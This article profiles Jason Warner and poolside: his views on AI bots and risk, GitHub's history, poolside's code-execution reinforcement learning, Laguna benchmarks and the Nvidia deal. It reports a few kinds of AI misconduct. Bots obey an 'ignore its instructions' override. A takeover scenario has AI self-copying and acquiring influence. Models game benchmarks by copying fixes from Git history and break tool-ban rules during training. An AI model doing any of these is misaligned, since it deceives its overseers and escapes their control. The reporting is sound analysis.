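Warner considered bots on social media a present danger. On Dare to Disrupt, he said that AI-run bots already produced most of the nastiest exchanges on Twitter, now X, and that most people didn't know. As evidence, he described how users tell a suspected bot to ignore its instructions and write a poem about butterflies, and the bot obeys. This shows that some accounts are bots, but not how many. In September 2020, before Copilot's launch, he told Modern CTO that he had "a little bit of fear" about social media's power to shape opinion, and called himself a long-term optimist and short-term pessimist.

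Warner dismissed the "Terminator scenario", in which AI turns on humanity, as "not a real one". He complained that the debate had become emotional and drew attention away from harms like the bots, but he offered no argument about whether people could control a very capable AI. His complaint is a reason to care about bots, but the danger of AI turning on humanity could also be real.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had made the opposing case three months earlier in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They argued that companies were racing to build systems that pursue goals on their own, though nobody knew how to make such systems reliably pursue the intended goals. A capable system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire money and influence, and copy itself to other computers before anyone could stop it.

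Warner accepts much of the first half of this argument, since he predicted autonomous software and was building towards it. The disagreement is about control. According to AI Engineer's biography, Warner wants coding agents in business, government and defence to have limited permissions and human oversight. Those precautions make sense for today's agents, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that people could still enforce them on a system much more capable than its overseers.

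## How did the GitHub years lead to poolside, and what came of it?

Warner and Eiso Kant founded poolside in April 2023, almost two years after Warner left GitHub. Warner describes the company as a continuation of what he was trying to do at GitHub. Kant had been trying to get neural networks to write code since 2015, and ChatGPT was the turning point for him.

### The company Warner tried to buy

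Warner told Dare to Disrupt in August 2024 that GitHub was "a code host, that's all" when he joined in 2017. He wanted to build a complete development platform "infused by intelligence", where people could write, test and release software with AI helping throughout. He tried to buy Kant's company to supply the AI. The purchase fell through, but the two men became friends.

Warner didn't name the company, but it was almost certainly source{d}, which Kant ran until the end of 2019. Warner recalled building Actions after the failed purchase, and Actions dates from before the Microsoft sale of June 2018, so the attempt probably took place in 2017 or early 2018.

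Kant's firm, source{d}, had broader aims than the "coding-completion company" described in AI Engineer's biography of Warner. In *Source{d} Applies Machine Learning to Help Companies Manage Their Code Bases*, an article from the time, Kant compared searching for code on GitHub to searching the web in 1996. He complained that no programming tool learned from the trillions of lines of code already written.

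In July 2026, Kant told Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory* that he owed his interest to a 2015 article by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had trained small networks to predict text one letter at a time. Kant switched his startup to the idea overnight. About 40 people worked on it for four or five years, spent $12 million of investors' money and failed. He now thinks they were on the right track but should have kept making the models bigger, which is also the lesson Warner drew from OpenAI's success.

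The attempt to buy source{d} is the best evidence that Warner wanted AI in GitHub well before Copilot, although it comes from his own later account. Kant's story suggests that source{d} could not have given GitHub anything like Copilot in 2018.

According to AI Engineer, Warner spent the years between GitHub and poolside at Redpoint Ventures, where he and Kant incubated the company. Warner left Redpoint in June 2023, according to The Org, a directory of company staff. Kant, meanwhile, hardly looked at language models for two years. When ChatGPT came out, people started texting him about his old work, and he felt vindicated.

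Before raising any money, the founders discussed a deal in which one of the smaller cloud companies would pay for their computing power in return for about half the business. The cloud company's executives didn't want their own AI team to overhear, so they suggested talking by the pool, which gave poolside its name.

The founders instead raised a $126 million seed round led by the French billionaire Xavier Niel and the American firm Felicis, French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview* reported in 2023. The sum was close to an earlier estimate by Adam Smith, whose code-completion startup Kite had failed. Smith said in 2022, in remarks quoted on Slashdot, that building a tool that could write code reliably might cost more than $100 million, and that nobody had tried yet.

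### "A job not done"

Warner told Dare to Disrupt that poolside continued the GitHub story because it was "a job not done". GitHub was making a lot of money inside Microsoft, he said, but the product was "starting to get stagnant again" and GitHub had lost its view of where software was going. He thought GitHub had also been stagnant when he joined. He added that he couldn't be angry with Microsoft for changing direction, since the company had never been his.

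GitHub's record supports the first half of this better than the second. Slashdot reported that more than 1.2 million developers used Copilot during the preview, before GitHub began charging $10 a month for it. By August 2024, GitHub had also added a chat assistant and previewed Copilot Workspace, which turned a written request into a plan and then into code changes. These products may have fallen short of Warner's vision, but GitHub was still developing AI tools. Warner was also running a competitor when he complained.

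### Training a model by running its code

Copilot relied on a model OpenAI had trained, and it didn't run the code it suggested. Poolside trained its own models from scratch, and running code was central to the training. Warner called the method reinforcement learning via code execution feedback and described it as the company's "little secret sauce". In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

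Kant told Latent Space that he and Warner bet in 2023 that reinforcement learning would do more than anything else to improve language models, a view he said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't yet share. The whole industry has since adopted it. Others also applied reinforcement learning to code. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presented another way to train models on the results of running code. Models were known to struggle to improve their code by revising it, compared with making several fresh attempts, and the method was meant to address this.

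Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the company's version in detail. Suppose a repository holds a calendar program that once counted one day too few whenever a leap day fell between two dates, and a programmer fixed the bug and added tests for the fix.

Poolside turns this recorded change, called a commit, into a task. The model receives a description of the problem and a copy of the repository, but not the tests. Poolside keeps the task only if the programmer's fix passes the tests and an empty answer fails them. This check and some further filters reduced about 236,000 commits to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

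The model then attempts the task several times, each in a separate container, a sealed-off environment where it can read files, edit code and run commands. When the model stops, poolside runs the hidden tests. An attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails or runs out of time, with small penalties for badly formed commands, giving up too early and steps that cause errors.

Poolside compares each reward with those of the other attempts at the same task, because success on an easy task should count for less. If attempt *j* has reward *r*ⱼ and contains *w*ⱼ tokens written by the model, the baseline for attempt *i* is the average reward of all the other attempts, weighted by length:

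*b*ᵢ = (sum of *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ over all *j* ≠ *i*) / (sum of *w*ⱼ over all *j* ≠ *i*)

The attempt's "advantage" is *r*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. Four attempts at the calendar bug might turn out like this:

| Attempt | Tokens written | Tests | Reward | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Pass | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 20,000 | Fail | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 30,000 | Pass | 1 | 0.14 | +0.86 |
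| 4 | 40,000 | Fail | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The update makes the tokens in attempts 1 and 3 more likely and those in attempts 2 and 4 less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The model may have changed since it wrote an attempt, so poolside multiplies each token's adjustment by the ratio of the current model's probability for that token to the earlier model's. It caps this ratio at 5 so that no single token has too much influence.

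If all four attempts had passed, or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the tests. Poolside therefore dropped tasks that its starting model always or never solved, and picked the harder remaining tasks more often.

The Laguna models' coding skill comes only partly from execution feedback. Before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, poolside trained them on more than 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code and synthetic text, and then trained them to imitate coding sessions produced by another company's open model.

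### What passing tests cannot show

If the calendar tests only checked dates in 2024, code that added a day in that year and in no other leap year would pass and earn the model the full reward. Passing tests also doesn't show that code is secure or readable, or that anyone wanted the change. Warner partly conceded this when he called software "almost fully" deterministic, with human taste as the exception.

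A model can also pass good tests without solving the problem. Poolside found that all four coding benchmarks it used were open to this kind of cheating. A model could sometimes find the original fix in leftover Git history or on the web and copy it.

During reinforcement learning, poolside's models also tended to become worse at following instructions unless poolside trained them separately to do so. They broke rules such as a ban on using certain tools. Poolside added examples of the model obeying such rules, and built a separate judge to check each example.

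### Why start with code?

Warner told AI Native Dev in August 2024 that AI would reach human-level reasoning and planning in software before any other field. Poolside's explanation, given on its website, is that programming takes broad knowledge, long plans and intricate reasoning, yet every experiment can run on a computer. Compilers, tests and speed measurements show whether the model was right, so it can keep training on new problems.

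This is a good argument for starting with a subject where computers can check the answers, but it applies to mathematics as well as software, and poolside used maths problems with numerical answers in its own reinforcement learning.

Warner also told Dare to Disrupt that an AI model for software would eventually spread to general uses, and that people were wrong to expect general-purpose AI to take over software instead. He said a company that solved AI for software would be "one of the most important companies in the world".

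The founders explained the bet in a May 2025 interview with Bronsdon (2025), *First Code, Then AGI*. Warner called poolside "an AGI company", and Kant called code a "proxy task for intelligence". They presented specialisation as a way to spend a limited budget. Early in training, their models could plan a trip to London or write a poem. About a third of the way through, poolside shifted the training heavily towards software, though turning "a couple of dials" would have kept the models more general.

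They also started with demanding customers, such as makers of MRI machines and drone software, and installed the models inside the customer's own network. Copilot sent its users' code to Microsoft's servers, but Warner didn't want to ask companies to hand over their source code.

The obvious objection is that the best general-purpose models are also the best at coding. If learning to code helps a model with other subjects, the reverse may also be true. In that case, a company with much more computing power can train on everything and still beat the specialist.

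### Laguna against its rivals

Poolside released its first open-weight models, Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1, in April 2026, and anyone can download and run them. XS.2 has 33 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen models come in almost the same size, so they make a fair comparison.

Before the final stages of training, XS.2 beat Qwen3.5 on three of five coding tests and lost on all five tests of maths and general knowledge or reasoning. This fits a model specialised for coding, though its leads in coding were mostly small. The finished XS.2 lost to the newer Qwen3.6 on all four coding-agent benchmarks. It scored 69.9% to Qwen's 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs, and 35.7% to 51.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests longer jobs on the command line.

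Laguna S 2.1 did much better. It has 118 billion parameters, and Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) compared it with rivals on 21 July. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Laguna S 2.1 (118 billion parameters) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max (1.6 trillion) | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | Claude Fable 5 (undisclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 64.0 | 88.3 | 88.0 |
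| SWE-Bench Pro | 59.4 | 55.4 | – | 80.3 |
| DeepSWE | 40.4 | 9.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| SWE Atlas (questions about code) | 46.2 | 27.2 | – | – |
| Toolathlon Verified | 49.7 | 55.9 | – | – |

Laguna beat a DeepSeek model almost 14 times its size on every coding benchmark in the table. This supports the founders' case that a small company can get further by concentrating on code, although better data or training methods could also explain the result. But Laguna was far behind the leading general-purpose models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first on Terminal-Bench, with 88.8%, and on DeepSWE, with 73%. That month, Kant told Latent Space that Fable and GPT-5.6 were the best models in the world. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

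The evidence that coding skill spreads to other work is weaker. Kant said Laguna S was great at in-depth research without any training for it, and had done well on a legal benchmark, but poolside hadn't tested this carefully enough to publish the result. Toolathlon offers a partial check because it covers work in many everyday applications as well as technical ones. DeepSeek's model beat Laguna on Toolathlon, though it lost to Laguna on all the coding tests. Laguna still beat some larger models on Toolathlon, but it had also trained on ordinary web text and conversation, so a good score wouldn't show that the ability came from code.

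### The lost cluster and the Nvidia deal

Warner warned in August 2024 that AI companies were on a "treadmill" of ever larger computing clusters. Poolside had just closed a funding round, and he said it was one of fewer than 15 companies with more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips in a cluster. In July 2026, Kant still described poolside as having about 10,000 H200s.

In late 2025, Dataconomy relayed a Bloomberg report that poolside was raising $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Investors had committed more than $1 billion, and Nvidia was considering investing up to $1 billion. Poolside later told its investors, in a letter quoted in TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, that it had six weeks to find $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 newer GB300 chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster.

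The founders began discussing open weights at the start of 2026. Warner had earlier said, in a statement on the investor Inovia's website, that "only a handful of companies will reach AGI". Kant later told Latent Space that he would rather see 100 companies building such models than five, even if poolside were one of the five. He admitted that the change was easier because poolside wasn't at the frontier.

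On 21 August 2026, news broke that Nvidia would pay poolside $6 billion to license its Model Factory, the software poolside used to build and test its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 poolside employees and agreed to invest $1 billion in the remaining company, at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment. Poolside can still license the software to others, and it plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027.

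Poolside told investors that this was neither an acquisition nor a purchase of its staff. But Kant had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on Laguna S. If most of the offers went to them, Nvidia could hire nearly the whole team.

The three founders, Warner, Kant and Margarida Garcia, are staying. Warner and Kant appear to share the title of chief executive. AI Engineer's biography, which covers events up to April 2026, calls Warner co-chief executive, and Latent Space introduced Kant as co-CEO in July. Older biographies call Warner chief executive, while TNW gives that title to Kant.

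In the letter, poolside also revised the idea behind the company. In 2024, Warner had called software the most important field for AI. Poolside now told its investors that open models would make human-level AI cheap and turn software into "a low margin commodity". It expected the most valuable work to be in problems that need real-world experiments, such as curing cancer. Such problems lack the quick, automatic feedback that had made code attractive. The founders said they were "not ready to share the updated vision", and they don't appear to have announced it since.
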